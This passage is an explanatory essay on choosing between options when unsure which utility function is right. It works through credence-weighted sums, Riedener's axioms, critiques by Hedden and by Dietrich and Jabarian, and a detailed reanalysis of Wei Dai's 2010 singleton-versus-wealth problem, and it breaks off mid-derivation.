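# Uncertainty between utility functions: when a credence-weighted average favours the long shot

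## Utility functions, curvature and the weighted sum

Decision theory is the study of how to choose between options whose results are uncertain. Its basic tool is the utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, with a higher number when there is more reason to bring that outcome about. For a good that comes in amounts, such as money or years of life, the function gives the value of each amount, and its shape determines which gambles are worth taking. People disagree about that shape, and a single person can be unsure whether, for example, value grows with the logarithm of the amount or with its square root.

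Someone who is unsure which utility function is right, but still has to choose, can weight each candidate function by their degree of belief in it, add the weighted functions together, and take the option with the highest expected total. Philosophers call this maximising expected choiceworthiness, or MEC. In 2010, Wei Dai published a decision problem on the discussion site LessWrong that sets a universe-sized prize against a million-fold gain in wealth. The answer depends on how much influence MEC gives to a function that one hardly believes in.

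### Expected utility and curvature

The standard way to evaluate an option whose outcome is uncertain is to multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the products. The sum is the option's expected utility. The probabilities are usually credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* works through an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, has three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C is a perfect cure and the other will kill him, but she cannot tell which is which. If the cure has a utility of 100, partial relief 90 and death −100, then B and C each have an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, while A has 90. Jill should prescribe A, even though she knows that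 one of the other drugs would do better.

For amounts of a good, the two candidate functions look like this:

| Amount held | Logarithm (base 10) | Logarithm (natural) | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 2 | 4.61 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 9.21 | 100 |

The log view is the hypothesis that utility grows with the logarithm of the amount held. On this view, multiplying any holding by 100 adds 2 units of utility (in base 10). On the square-root view, going from 1 to 100 adds 9 units and going from 100 to 10,000 adds 90. Both functions flatten as the holding grows, and curvature describes how quickly extra units lose value. As a holding grows from 100 to 10,000, the value of one more unit falls a hundredfold on the log view but only tenfold on the square-root view. Economists often measure curvature by $-x\,u''(x)/u'(x)$, which is 1 for the logarithm, ½ for the square root and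 0 for a straight line. Neither function has an upper limit. The logarithm also falls without limit as the holding approaches zero, so any case that uses it needs a starting amount above zero.

The difference affects how gambles compare with certain outcomes. On the log view, a fair coin toss that leaves a person with either 10,000 or 1 has an expected utility of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2, exactly the utility of holding 100 for certain. On the square-root view, its expected utility is 50.5, the utility of holding about 2,550. If the chance of getting the 10,000 is lowered and the alternative is a sure 100, someone who holds the log view should take the gamble only if that chance is better than one in two. Someone who holds the square-root view should take it if the chance is better than one in eleven. A small reduction in curvature can therefore make a long shot (a small chance of a very large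 gain) better than a safe option (a likely or certain modest gain).

A person can turn down the gamble without disliking risk itself. Dietrich and Jabarian (2021), in *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, give the example of a person who prefers an astronomical fortune for sure to an even chance of twice that fortune or nothing. Doubling the fortune would add little value and losing it would remove a great deal, so even someone indifferent to risk about value would take the sure fortune. Aversion to risk about value is a separate attitude, and neither the log view nor the square-root view includes it. On both views, the worth of a gamble is the expectation of the function.

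Multiplying all of a utility function's values by a positive number $a$ and adding a constant $b$ doesn't change how it ranks options, because every option's expected utility changes from $E[U]$ to $aE[U]+b$. For example, the table has two logarithm columns. The natural logarithm is about 2.303 times the base-10 logarithm, so switching between them never changes a person's choices. The log view therefore doesn't determine how large its unit is, or how that unit compares with a unit on the square-root function.

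### Adding across views

Jill is uncertain about facts. *Uncertain Values* (Riedener 2021) contrasts her case with one of value uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which utility function is right. Raphael has one pill, which he can use to relieve either Martha's mild headache or the much greater pain of a donkey called Baldwin. He knows what the pill will do, but not whether a human's pain matters so much more than a donkey's that Martha should have it. He would still be uncertain about this if he knew all the facts about their pain.

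Most real choices involve both kinds, and the credence-weighted sum covers both:

$$W(A)=\sum_i q_i\sum_x p_A(x)\,U_i(x)$$

Here $p_A(x)$ is the probability that option $A$ leads to outcome $x$, $U_i$ is one of the candidate utility functions, and $q_i$ is one's credence in it. The inner sum is ordinary expected utility on a single view. The outer sum averages those results across the views. With only the log view and the square-root view in play, and a credence of $q$ in the square-root view, it reduces to

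$$W(A)=(1-q)\,E_A[\log x]+q\,E_A[\sqrt{x}].$$

Suppose the choice is between a sure 100 and a gamble that gives a 20% chance of 10,000 and 1 otherwise. With base-10 logarithmic utility, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.8 and the sure 100 has 2, so the gamble is worse by 1.2. With square-root utility, the values are 20.8 and 10, so the gamble is better by 10.8. If $q$ is the credence in the square-root view, the two options tie when $10.8q = 1.2(1-q)$, which gives a break-even credence of 0.1. A person who is 85% confident in the log view, and so has a credence of 0.15 in the square-root view, therefore takes the gamble.

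But if she had written the log view in natural logarithms, the shortfall would have been 2.76 instead of 1.2, the break-even credence would have been a little over 0.20, and she would have kept the sure 100. Her opinion about logarithms is the same in both calculations. Only the common scale has changed, which is the choice of units that makes one unit on one function comparable with one unit on the other. Adding a constant to a function doesn't affect her choice, because the same credences apply to every option and the constants cancel. But multiplying one function by ten has exactly the same effect as multiplying its credence by ten relative to the others.

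In *Does MITE Make Right?*, Hedden gives an example in which the natural-looking scale gives a very bad result. Someone is unsure whether to rank worlds by total happiness or by average happiness. A policy would raise the population from 6 billion to 24 billion and cut average happiness from $x$ to $x/2$. Total happiness would rise by $6{,}000{,}000{,}000x$, while the average would fall by $x/2$. If she weights these changes by her credences and adds them without rescaling, she should adopt the policy unless she is more than 99.9999999916% confident that the average is what counts. Hedden thinks this is crazy, and that any multiplier chosen to prevent it would be arbitrary. Several proposals offer principled ways to choose multipliers, but they are additions to the weighted sum, which does not itself include one.

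### Why add at all?

The simplest argument for the rule is by analogy. When Jill compares the drugs, she considers how likely each result is and how much is at stake if it happens. A person unsure about value seems to have the same two things to consider. Hedden ultimately rejects the rule, but he grants that this is what makes it attractive, and he points out what two obvious rivals leave out. Under My Favourite Theory, a person acts on the view in which she has most credence. If she is 51% confident that an act is slightly better than the alternative and 49% confident that it is monstrous, she goes ahead. Under a maximin rule, she looks only at the worst that each act could be on any view, so her confidence in the various views makes no difference.

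My Favourite Theory has a further weakness, noted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Its results depend on how finely one divides the theories, and a fine division can leave the "favourite" with less than 1% of one's credence. This matters for curvature because uncertainty about it is easy to divide finely. Dietrich and Jabarian distinguish uncertainty about a principle from uncertainty about a parameter, and the log and square-root views differ in something close to a parameter. Anyone who takes both views seriously should presumably take the intermediate curvatures seriously too, and it would be odd to let the single most probable one decide everything.

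The analogy is incomplete, though, because Jill has one utility function and hence one scale, whereas the person with two functions has to find a common scale before averaging them.

A more ambitious argument starts from a theorem the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose each member of a society has preferences that satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and the society's preferences also satisfy them and respect unanimous agreement among the members. Then a weighted sum of the members' utilities represents the society's preferences. In an argument that goes back to his Oxford thesis, *Maximising Expected Value Under Axiological Uncertainty* (2015), Riedener replaces the individuals with theories of value, and the social preferences with a ranking of options that takes account of both kinds of uncertainty. He calls this the ranking by "m-value", short for meta-value.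 His subject is moral value, but the reasoning applies to any set of utility functions that meet his conditions. The log view and the square-root view meet them, at least for finitely many outcomes with positive holdings.

The conditions are five axioms. Four, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, must hold both for each theory and for the overall ranking. The fifth links the theories to the overall ranking.

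*Transitivity* requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. This rules out the proposal to choose whichever option has the highest probability of being right, because that rule can produce a circular ranking, favouring A over B, B over C and C over A.

*Completeness* requires that, of any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. This excludes incomparability, and Riedener regards it as the least plausible of the axioms. A successful musician's life may be neither better nor worse than a successful lawyer's. If the two lives were equally good, one more good concert would make the musician's life better than the lawyer's, but it may not, so the lives may be incomparable. Likewise, a gain in beauty on a theory that values beauty may be incomparable with a gain in welfare on a theory that values welfare. Riedener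 later proves a version of the theorem without this axiom.

*Independence* is the condition that if A is better than B, then a lottery between A and some third option C is better than the same lottery with B in place of A. This excludes one kind of caution about value. In Riedener's example, two theories are equally credible. Option X is worth 0 on the first and 31 on the second, and option Y is worth 30 on the first and 0 on the second. A cautious person might average the square roots of these values (the square root here expresses her attitude to risk and is unrelated to the square-root view). X then scores 2.78 and Y 2.74, so X is better. But a coin toss between X and Y has an expected value of 15 on the first theory and 15.5 on the second, and scores 3.90. She therefore ranks the coin toss above X, although it differs from X only in giving her Y, which she considers worse, half the time.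 Riedener takes this to count against her caution, but concedes that one could count it against Independence instead. That response has some force, since the coin toss has positive expected value on both theories.

*Continuity* requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some lottery between A and C is better than B and another is worse. This excludes infinite differences in value, theories on which one good always takes precedence over another, and any credence cut-off below which a theory stops counting. The last exclusion matters a great deal for long shots, because the most natural way to stop a utility function with a credence of one in a million from affecting the decision is to round that credence down to zero. Anyone who does so must give up Continuity, and must also give up the fifth condition unless the neglected function can still break ties.

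The fifth axiom is the *Pareto Condition*. If two options are equally good on every theory with nonzero credence, they are equally good overall; if one is at least as good on all of them and better on some, it is better overall. My Favourite Theory violates this condition. Suppose the favourite theory has a credence of 0.6 and ranks two options equally, while the other theory, with a credence of 0.4, ranks one of them higher. A person who follows her favourite theory must treat the options as equally good. Adding a rule for ties does not solve the problem, because the five axioms together allow only a weighted sum. The Pareto Condition also excludes a second kind of caution, in which one discounts the value of each final outcome separately. A person certain of a single theory could then prefer a sure 20 to an even chance of 10 or 31, though the gamble is better on the only theory she believes.

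These conditions imply that there is a set of functions, one for each theory, that represent the theories' own rankings and whose sum represents the overall ranking. To turn this sum into a credence-weighted sum of *values*, Riedener defines two differences in value on different theories as equal when they count equally in the overall ranking. Critics have called this definition circular. He replies that the axioms establish nearly all of the result, and that the definition rules out only one further possibility, that some theory might have a constant extra weight beyond its credence.

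The reply seems fair, but it leaves a problem for someone who wants to use the sum to decide what to do. The argument shows that she should add, but she has to get the multipliers from her own judgements about mixed cases. If she already judges that the sure 100 and the 20% gamble tie when her credence in the square-root view is 0.1, that judgement fixes the base-10 scale, and she can apply it elsewhere. The theorem does not supply such a judgement if she lacks one.

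### Whether value uncertainty should count

Hedden accepts Riedener's proof, but he reports having "little or no independent grip" on which options are better relative to uncertainty about morality, and he suspects that most people are in the same position. In ordinary expected utility theory, by contrast, people already have plenty of preferences for the theory to make consistent.

Hedden's deeper objection is to the premise that there is any such ranking for the axioms to govern. He distinguishes three senses of "ought". The objective ought depends on how things actually are, the subjective ought depends on one's beliefs about the facts, and the "super-subjective" ought would also depend on one's beliefs about morality. Philosophers introduced the subjective ought because people often lack access to the relevant facts, need guidance they can use, and are excused from blame by innocent ignorance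 of facts. Hedden doubts that any of these reasons supports a super-subjective ought. Fundamental moral truths may be knowable by reflection alone, and so accessible in principle to everyone. A person in doubt has ordinary reasons to keep thinking, but hedging between moral views suggests an unattractive concern with doing whatever turns out to be right, rather than with people's welfare or justice. Moral ignorance may not excuse people from blame, and even if it does, a brutal upbringing can too, yet nobody concludes that there is a special sense of "ought" that depends on upbringing. Hedden presents all this as tentative.

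Riedener answers that the ranking is a standard for assessing options and need not be anyone's motive. He adds that people who must act before they have found the truth about value still have to decide whether a small risk of doing something terrible is worth taking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions another difficulty for Hedden's side, raised by the philosopher Abelard Podgorski. When a person's factual and moral beliefs are correlated, ignoring the moral ones will sometimes lead her to an act that is certain to be morally worse than an available alternative.

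It is also unclear how far Hedden's case applies to questions about curvature. The claim that we can find the answer by reflection has some force for the value of additional lives, but much less for the value of additional money to a particular person, which seems to be at least partly a fact about how her life would go. To that extent, her uncertainty is the same kind as Jill's, and even Hedden would accept that it affects what she ought to do.

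### Risk about value

Dietrich and Jabarian reject the premise that every theory of value must rate a gamble at the expected value of its outcomes, though they do not dispute that the ranking exists or reject expected value itself. Riedener builds this premise in, partly by restricting his theorem to theories that satisfy the axioms and partly by defining the size of a difference in value by its effect on the ranking of gambles. Dietrich and Jabarian side with the economist Amartya Sen, who objected to Harsanyi that a utility function derived from a ranking of gambles is only one of many numerical representations of that ranking and need not measure value.

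Once one allows theories that are averse to risk about value, the usual weighted sum behaves oddly. Take two such theories, with a credence of one half in each. One option leads for certain to an outcome worth 4 on one theory and 0 on the other. A second option is a coin toss between an outcome worth 4 on both theories and an outcome worth 0 on both, and because the theories are averse to risk, each rates the toss at 1 and not at 2. Either way the person faces an even chance of 4 or 0. Dietrich and Jabarian compare four ways of taking the expectation:

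| What one averages | Risk from value uncertainty | Risk from factual uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| The worth of the whole option on each theory (the usual sum) | 2 | 1 |
| The worth of each final outcome on each theory | 2 | 2 |
| The worth, on each theory, of the combined spread of values | 1 | 1 |
| The worth, on each theory, of the spread of values that each outcome has across theories | 1 | 2 |

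The usual sum includes a penalty for factual risk but none for risk that comes from uncertainty about value, even though the person is certain that risk aversion is correct. Dietrich and Jabarian prove that all such versions agree if and only if she is certain that the value of a gamble is the expected value of its outcomes.

Someone undecided only between the log view and the square-root view, as defined above, is certain that no further aversion to risk about value is needed, so the four versions agree for her. The sum is then neutral about risk from either source, and an advantage of 200 units on a view with a credence of 1% counts for as much as an advantage of 2 units on a view she is sure of. The versions differ if she suspects instead that the logarithm or the square root gives only the value of amounts, and that some aversion to risk about value should be added. The third version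 then treats the possibility that the square-root view is false as one more risk that counts against the long shot.

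## The 2010 problem: a universe-sized prize or a million-fold gain in wealth

Dai's problem grew out of a disagreement about how to handle moral uncertainty. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord had worked out a proposal for people who are unsure which moral theory is right, and Bostrom posted it in January 2009. Such a person would imagine delegates for the theories negotiating, each with bargaining power proportional to the person's confidence in the theory they represent. The economist Robin Hanson replied that moral uncertainty needs no special treatment and that one should simply maximise expected utility. Bostrom answered that many ethical theories don't fit that framework, so it is hard to see how to combine them in this way.

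Dai chose a case in which Bostrom's answer doesn't apply. The person in his problem accepts that only outcomes matter, and she is unsure between two utility functions over the same good. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates the post, "Value Uncertainty and the Singleton Scenario", to 24 January 2010.

### The two projects

A singleton is a single agent that controls everything, such as an all-powerful world government. The person in the problem thinks there is a 1% chance that one will arise. If one does, her prospects are as good as a 1-in-5-billion chance of owning the entire universe. If not, she will own one five-billionth of the resources of the solar system, and the rest of the universe will go to beings like those Hanson described in his essay *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*.

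She can work on one of two projects. Project A raises the chance of a singleton from 1% to 1.001%. Project B doesn't change that chance but multiplies her wealth in the other scenario by a million, so that she would own one five-thousandth of the solar system.

Dai measures resources in bits of negentropy. Every useful activity produces entropy, or disorder, and negentropy is roughly how much more entropy a civilisation can produce before it has to stop. He assumes the solar system has $10^{77}$ bits and the universe has $10^{120}$. The person is an egoist who cares little about what other people do with their resources. She has a credence of 99% in the log view and 1% in the square-root view.

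Dai says he deliberately chose numbers that favour B. The person is nearly certain of the view that makes very large holdings less attractive, and she has to choose between a million-fold gain in wealth and a change of one in 100,000 in the chance of a singleton. He also wanted to know, as a practical matter, whether people who think a singleton very unlikely but potentially very valuable should put most of their effort into making one more likely or making it turn out better.

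### The result on each view

Her initial share of the solar system is $10^{77}/(5\times10^9)=2\times10^{67}$ bits, and Project B would raise it to $2\times10^{73}$. With natural logarithms, the possible outcomes have these utilities:

| Outcome | Log view | Square-root view |
|---|---|---|
| Owning the universe | 276.3 | $10^{60}$ |
| A 1-in-5-billion chance of owning it | $5.5\times10^{-8}$ | $2\times10^{50}$ |
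| Her initial share of the solar system | 155.0 | $4.5\times10^{33}$ |
| A million times that share | 168.8 | $4.5\times10^{36}$ |

The second row requires an assumption about what she has if she loses the lottery for the universe. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so if losing left her with nothing, both projects would be infinitely bad on the log view, because a singleton remains possible under each. The table instead gives losing a utility of zero, which on the log view is the utility of holding a single bit.

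On the log view, Project B has a 99% chance of adding $\ln(10^6)\approx13.82$ to her utility, an expected gain of about 13.68. Project A lowers her expected utility by 0.0015, because it makes her a little more likely to swap a secure share of the solar system for a lottery ticket that almost certainly loses. So B is better by about 13.7. This figure would change only in the third decimal place if losers of the lottery kept their original share.

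On the square-root view, Project A adds $0.00001\times2\times10^{50}=2\times10^{45}$. Project B adds

$$0.99\times(4.472\times10^{36}-4.472\times10^{33})\approx4.42\times10^{36}.$$

A's gain is about 450 million times larger than this. A is therefore better by about $2\times10^{45}$, although it raises her chance of owning the universe by only $0.00001\times(2\times10^{-10})=2\times10^{-15}$, or two in a million billion.

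### The weighted sum

Weighted by her credences, A's lead on the square-root view is $0.01\times2\times10^{45}=2\times10^{43}$ and B's lead on the log view is $0.99\times13.7\approx13.5$, so she should choose A.

If $q$ is her credence in the square-root view, the two projects tie when

$$q\times2\times10^{45}=(1-q)\times13.7,$$

which gives a break-even credence of about $7\times10^{-45}$. This is roughly the probability that a fair coin lands heads 147 times in a row. The figure does depend on writing the two functions as a plain natural logarithm and a plain square root, and one commenter on the post pointed out that it is unclear which rescalings of them should count.

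At these credences, the weighted value of one more bit to someone who holds $x$ bits is $0.99/x$ from the log view and $0.005/\sqrt{x}$ from the square-root view. The two are equal at about 39,000 bits. Above that, most of the value of each extra bit comes from the square-root view, despite its credence of only 1%. The person in the problem starts with $2\times10^{67}$ bits.

Dai drew a similar conclusion about a single set of values in a post six days later, which *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* summarises. Human values have many components, but most don't scale with the available resources, so the few that do can dominate the future. The components in that post are all things that people do value, whereas the component that dominates in the January 24 problem is one that the person thinks she probably doesn't have.

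Dai took the result to favour concentrating on the singleton scenario, and asked Hanson, who thought people already paid it too much attention, where their calculations differed. Dai also noted that a vote among delegates would go the other way, 99 to 1.

One commenter thought the example too complicated and suggested a simpler one. A person thinks there is a 99.9% chance that an action has a utility of 0 under her values and a 0.1% chance that it has a utility of 1,000,000. Its expected utility is therefore 1,000, while an alternative has a certain utility of 1. The commenter thought it silly to treat this as anything but an ordinary expected-utility problem. Dai replied that he had wanted an example relevant to a real decision, and that he found the answer in the simple case "not quite intuitive either", especially with more extreme numbers.

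The simple version states all the utilities in the same unit, so it leaves out the problem of finding a common scale. Someone could accept the commenter's verdict without accepting that one unit of natural-log utility is worth one unit of square-root utility.

### Could Project A have a chance of only $10^{-30}$?

Dai wrote that A would still be better if the person had much less confidence in the square-root view, or if A's probability of success were something like $10^{-30}$ instead of 0.00001. He was right about confidence. At a credence of $10^{-10}$, which he gave in the discussion as an example of a much lower credence, the square-root view still contributes $2\times10^{35}$ in favour of A, while the log view contributes less than 14 in favour of B.

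The claim about A's probability of success appears to be wrong on the numbers in the post. Let $\delta$ be the amount by which A raises the chance of a singleton. On the square-root view, A's gain is $\delta\times2\times10^{50}$, while B's gain stays at $4.42\times10^{36}$. The two are equal when

$$\delta=\frac{4.42\times10^{36}}{2\times10^{50}}\approx2.2\times10^{-14}.$$

If $\delta$ is smaller than this, B is better on the square-root view too. With $\delta=10^{-30}$, A's gain is $2\times10^{20}$, so B's is about $2\times10^{16}$ times larger. Since B is also better on the log view, it is better overall however credence is divided between the two views and whatever their relative scale.

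When $\delta=10^{-30}$, B's square-root gain, weighted by the 1% credence, is $4.4\times10^{34}$, while A's is only $2\times10^{18}$. B's advantage is easy to miss if A's square-root gain is compared only with B's weighted log gain of 13.5, since A would then stay ahead until its chance of success fell below about $7\times10^{-48}$. Leaving out B's square-root gain does no harm in the original problem, because A's is 450 million times larger. Once A's chance of success has fallen by more than that factor, B has the higher weighted average.

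The claim fails even if "success" means owning the universe outright, with no lottery. A's gain would then be $10^{-30}\times10^{60}=10^{30}$, still far below $4.4\times10^{36}$.

A can still be the better choice if the utility function is less curved. If utility were proportional to negentropy, A with $\delta=10^{-30}$ would gain $2\times10^{80}$ and B about $2\times10^{73}$. For functions of the form $x^a$, where the square root has $a=0.5$ and a straight line has $a=1$, A is better at this probability if $a$ is above about 0.85. In the original problem, where $\delta=0.00001$, $a$ only needs to be above about 0.31. Someone who thought that value grew with the cube root of her holding should therefore choose A, but if she thought it grew with the fourth root, she should choose B.

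For the same reason, the result depends on the person in the problem considering only two functions. If she also gave the straight line a credence of $10^{-45}$, with no rescaling, it would add about $2\times10^{35}$ to A's weighted average in the $10^{-30}$ case. That would exceed B's $4.4\times10^{34}$ and make A better again. Dai's conclusion about very small probabilities could therefore be right for someone who considers a slightly wider range of functions, but it doesn't follow from uncertainty between the logarithm and the square root alone.

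### An equal share instead of a lottery

Commenters found the lottery the strangest part of the set-up. One objected that governments don't pick a citizen at random and devote the country's resources to her wishes, and don't try to merge everyone's values either. Another said nearly all the calculated utility came from the hope of becoming dictator of the universe, and would disappear once one accepted that this wouldn't happen.

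Dai replied that he had meant the lottery as a lower limit on what the person should expect from a singleton. A singleton that couldn't work out how to combine everyone's values could always pick someone at random and use that person's values. If people's utilities grow less than proportionally with resources, it could do better by giving everyone an equal share of the resources.

An equal share would be $10^{120}/(5\times10^9)=2\times10^{110}$ bits. It has a utility of about 254 on the log view and $1.4\times10^{55}$ on the square-root view, where it is about 70,000 times as good as the lottery. The results change as follows:

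| | Lottery for the universe | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| B's lead on the log view | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| A's lead on the square-root view | $2\times10^{45}$ | $1.4\times10^{50}$ |
| Break-even credence in the square-root view | $7\times10^{-45}$ | $1\times10^{-49}$ |
| Increase in the chance of a singleton at which the square-root view is neutral | $2\times10^{-14}$ | $3\times10^{-19}$ |

So removing the lottery strengthens the case for A, but the claim about $10^{-30}$ is still incorrect because that number is far below the new threshold of about $3\times10^{-19}$.

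Sharing also makes a singleton attractive on the log view, where moving from her initial share of the solar system to an equal share of the universe adds 99 units. Project A now has a small positive value on both views. But a person certain of the log view would prefer A to B only if A raised the probability of a singleton by about 0.14, from 1% to roughly 15%. A person certain of the square-root view would need an increase of only $3\times10^{-19}$. Under the weighted sum, a 1% credence in the square-root view gives practically the same threshold as certainty in it.

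### Would a singleton share anything?

Dai's reply shows that a singleton could treat its subjects at least as well as the lottery would, but not that it would want to. Someone who seized power for her own benefit could leave everyone else with nothing, and would have no reason to hold a lottery or divide the universe equally. His critic made roughly this complaint in response. He said that the argument now assumed a government that would give each person title to a trillion galaxies, and that calculating with such assumptions only obscured the fact that the strange conclusion came from them.

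The criticism changes the arithmetic less than one might expect. Suppose a singleton would be generous with probability $r$, and the person otherwise gets nothing. Project A's gain on the square-root view is then multiplied by $r$. With the lottery, A remains better on that view if $r$ is above about two in a billion, and with equal shares the threshold is about three in a hundred trillion. Many people would say that a singleton will certainly not share the universe equally, but far fewer would stand by odds of thirty trillion to one against it.

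The objection that a singleton is politically remote has the same limitation. A commenter pointed out that many people dislike the idea of world government, that even a single world currency is a long way off, and that a world government would probably take a long time to become all-powerful. These are good reasons to doubt the 1% starting probability, but that probability hardly affects the comparison. If it were one in a million, B's expected gain would rise by only about 1%, because B would be slightly more likely to pay off. The comparison depends on how much difference Project A makes. To reverse the square-root verdict, a critic has to argue that this difference is less than about $2\times10^{-14}$, even with the lottery.

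However, nobody has evidence that could distinguish a project that raises the chance of a singleton by $10^{-13}$ from one that lowers it by the same amount. The problem assumes that A helps, but someone working on a real project would have to show that her work helps before multiplying its effect by $10^{50}$.

The physical assumptions matter more than the political ones. In the problem, the universe has $10^{43}$ times as much negentropy as the solar system, which probably reflects an idea Dai had used in an earlier post, "Fair Division of Black-Hole Negentropy", which *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates to July 2009. A black hole can absorb entropy in proportion to the square of its mass, so a civilisation that gathers a thousand times as much matter into one black hole gets a million times as much negentropy.

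If usable resources grew only in proportion to mass, the same two bodies would differ by a factor of about $3\times10^{21}$. On the square-root view, the lottery version of A would then be worth less than a hundredth as much as B. Both views would favour B, so the weighted sum would have no conflict to resolve. With equal shares, A would still be ahead on the square-root view by a factor of more than 500. The verdict in the original version therefore depends on a speculative proposal about how an advanced civilisation would dispose of its waste heat, and the person in the problem has no uncertainty about that proposal.

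### Other people's resources

Dai gave no value to anything that other people or beings would do with the rest of the universe if no singleton arose. His critic objected that this required a person to value herself around $10^{32}$ times as much as others. He said that most people wouldn't save their own lives if a million others had to die as a result, which implies that they value themselves at most a million times as much as others.

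Dai answered that an egoist needn't apply the same discount to each additional person. She might, for example, value the entire rest of the universe at a billion times her own life, which wouldn't be enough to make B better. This is correct at least if the value of her own life is the square-root utility of her initial share of the solar system, $4.5\times10^{33}$. A billion times that is $4.5\times10^{42}$. Project A reduces the chance of the world without a singleton by 0.00001, so the expected loss is $4.5\times10^{37}$, compared with A's gain of $2\times10^{45}$. For B to be better on the square-root view, she would have to value what others did with the universe at about $4.5\times10^{16}$ times her own life.

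This reply works only for someone whose concern for others levels off very quickly. Dai thought that an altruist, who would have a completely different kind of utility function, should also prefer A, but he gave no calculation. Her own million-fold gain in wealth would hardly matter to her. Her choice would depend on whether a universe under a singleton was better for its inhabitants than one full of Hanson's frontier beings, which the problem doesn't specify. If the singleton's universe was worse, A would be harmful, and a less curved utility function could make the harm larger. Assuming egoism therefore simplifies the calculation and also guarantees that more resources under a singleton count as a benefit.

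Ord found the example odd for a different reason. He thought negentropy might be one of the most generally useful resources but was probably not good in itself, since what one does with it is more likely to be what matters. Uncertainty about how its value grows would then be uncertainty about facts, as with money. He accepted that people can be uncertain about value in matters of self-interest, but called this example "a strange case of self-interest". Dai replied that what he would do with negentropy depended largely on what he valued, which he didn't know.

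Both points seem right, and they concern different parts of the question. If the person knows that she wants only to have as many pleasant experiences as possible, it is a factual matter whether a million times the resources would give her a million times as many or only slightly more. But she may also be unsure whether a second trillion years of pleasant experience would be worth as much as the first, and she cannot learn that from physics. Even for the factual part, she would have to work out how much pleasant experience each bit would provide on each hypothesis, which she cannot do from a plain logarithm and a plain square root.

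### Is the square root a serious possibility for an egoist?

Another commenter disputed Dai's claim to have stacked the numbers in favour of B. Speaking as an egoist for the sake of argument, he said he was unsure whether his utility grew with the logarithm, the logarithm of the logarithm, or something even slower and perhaps bounded, but he ruled out the square root. He therefore argued that including the square root at all stacked the problem more than anything else did, and in favour of A.

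If those were the only candidates, the conflict would largely disappear. On the log-log view with equal shares, B's expected gain is about 0.085 and A's is about 0.000005. A bounded function that levels off at amounts a human could use would give almost no value to either project, because even the initial share of the solar system is far beyond that point. An egoist uncertain between the logarithm and these flatter functions should choose B.

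But the candidates have to exclude the square root completely, or very nearly. The commenter admitted that "not at all uncertain" was an overstatement, and with plain natural-log and square-root units, a credence of one in a trillion in the square root is $10^{32}$ times what A needs. He could ignore credences that small, but he would then have to give up the Continuity axiom in Riedener's argument for adding utilities.

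The commenter's further reply is harder to answer. He said that if he was wrong about something so basic in his own preferences, he might be wrong about almost anything else in them, and it would be arbitrary to single out the square root. An egoist like him should think it at least as likely that he wasn't really an egoist. He might then have to give some credence to egalitarian principles, which he thought would tend to favour B strongly. The person in the problem therefore can't calculate the weighted sum from one unlikely function alone, because other unlikely views may have stakes just as large and may count against A. This doesn't justify ignoring small credences, but a person who took her doubts about her own values seriously would have to include the other views, which Dai's two-function example leaves out.

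## A sure tenfold gain or a 1% chance of a larger one

The person in Dai's problem already owns $2\times10^{67}$ bits, and with a holding that large, even a tiny credence in the square-root view makes her choose the long shot. A smaller example shows where the square-root view begins to affect the choice. Suppose a person holds 1 unit of some good. She can take a sure tenfold gain, or a gamble with a 1% chance of multiplying her holding by $R$ and a 99% chance of leaving it unchanged.

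She uses $\ln x$ for the log view and $2(\sqrt{x}-1)$ for the square-root view. Both functions equal 0 at a holding of 1 and have a slope of 1 there, so she counts the first small gain as equally valuable on either view. That is a choice of common scale, and a different choice would move every threshold below that depends on her credence. If $q$ is her credence in the square-root view, the weighted sum is

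$$W(x)=(1-q)\ln x+2q(\sqrt{x}-1).$$

Since $W$ is a function of the holding, she behaves like someone who is certain that her utility function is $W$. Losing the gamble leaves her with a holding of 1, where $W$ is 0, so a long shot with probability $p$ is better than the sure gain when $p\,W(R)>W(10)$.

### How large the prize has to be

On the log view, the sure gain is worth $\ln 10\approx2.303$ and the long shot is worth $0.01\ln R$, so the long shot is better only if $R$ is above $10^{100}$. On the square-root view, the sure gain is worth about 4.325 and the long shot is worth $0.02(\sqrt{R}-1)$, so the long shot is better if $R$ is above about 47,000.

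A credence of 1% in the square-root view lowers the threshold from $10^{100}$ to about $1.1\times10^8$. At that prize, the sure gain is ahead by 2.12 on the log view, and the long shot is ahead by about 210 on the square-root view. One hundredth of 210 is just enough to offset 99 hundredths of 2.12.

For a given prize, the break-even credence is

$$q^*=\frac{a}{a+b},\qquad a=\ln 10-p\ln R,\qquad b=2p(\sqrt{R}-1)-2(\sqrt{10}-1),$$

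where $a$ is the sure gain's lead on the log view and $b$ is the long shot's lead on the square-root view. The second column below gives this credence for a 1% chance of the prize. The other columns give the chance of winning at which the two options tie, first for someone certain of the log view, then for someone with a 1% credence in the square-root view, and last for someone certain of the square-root view.

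| $R$ | Break-even credence at $p$ = 1% | Break-even chance, log view | Break-even chance, 1% credence | Break-even chance, square-root view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^5$ | 52% | 20% | 13% | 0.69% |
| $10^6$ | 12% | 17% | 6.9% | 0.22% |
| $10^8$ | 1.1% | 12.5% | 1.1% | 0.022% |
| $10^{10}$ | 0.10% | 10% | 0.11% | 0.0022% |
| $10^{12}$ | 0.010% | 8.3% | 0.012% | 0.00022% |

For large prizes, the break-even credence falls tenfold each time the prize grows a hundredfold. It never reaches zero, but it falls below any given positive credence if the prize is large enough.

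For large prizes, however, a person with a 1% credence in the square-root view needs about 54 times the chance of winning that someone certain of that view needs to prefer the gamble. Her low credence cuts the value of the prize by a factor of nearly 100, but it cuts the value of the sure gain only from 4.32 to 2.32, because the log view also counts a move from 1 to 10 as a substantial improvement.

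### Why the less curved function takes over

Relative risk aversion, the economists' measure of curvature, stays at 1 for the logarithm and ½ for the square root, but for $W$ it changes with the holding. To find it, differentiate twice:

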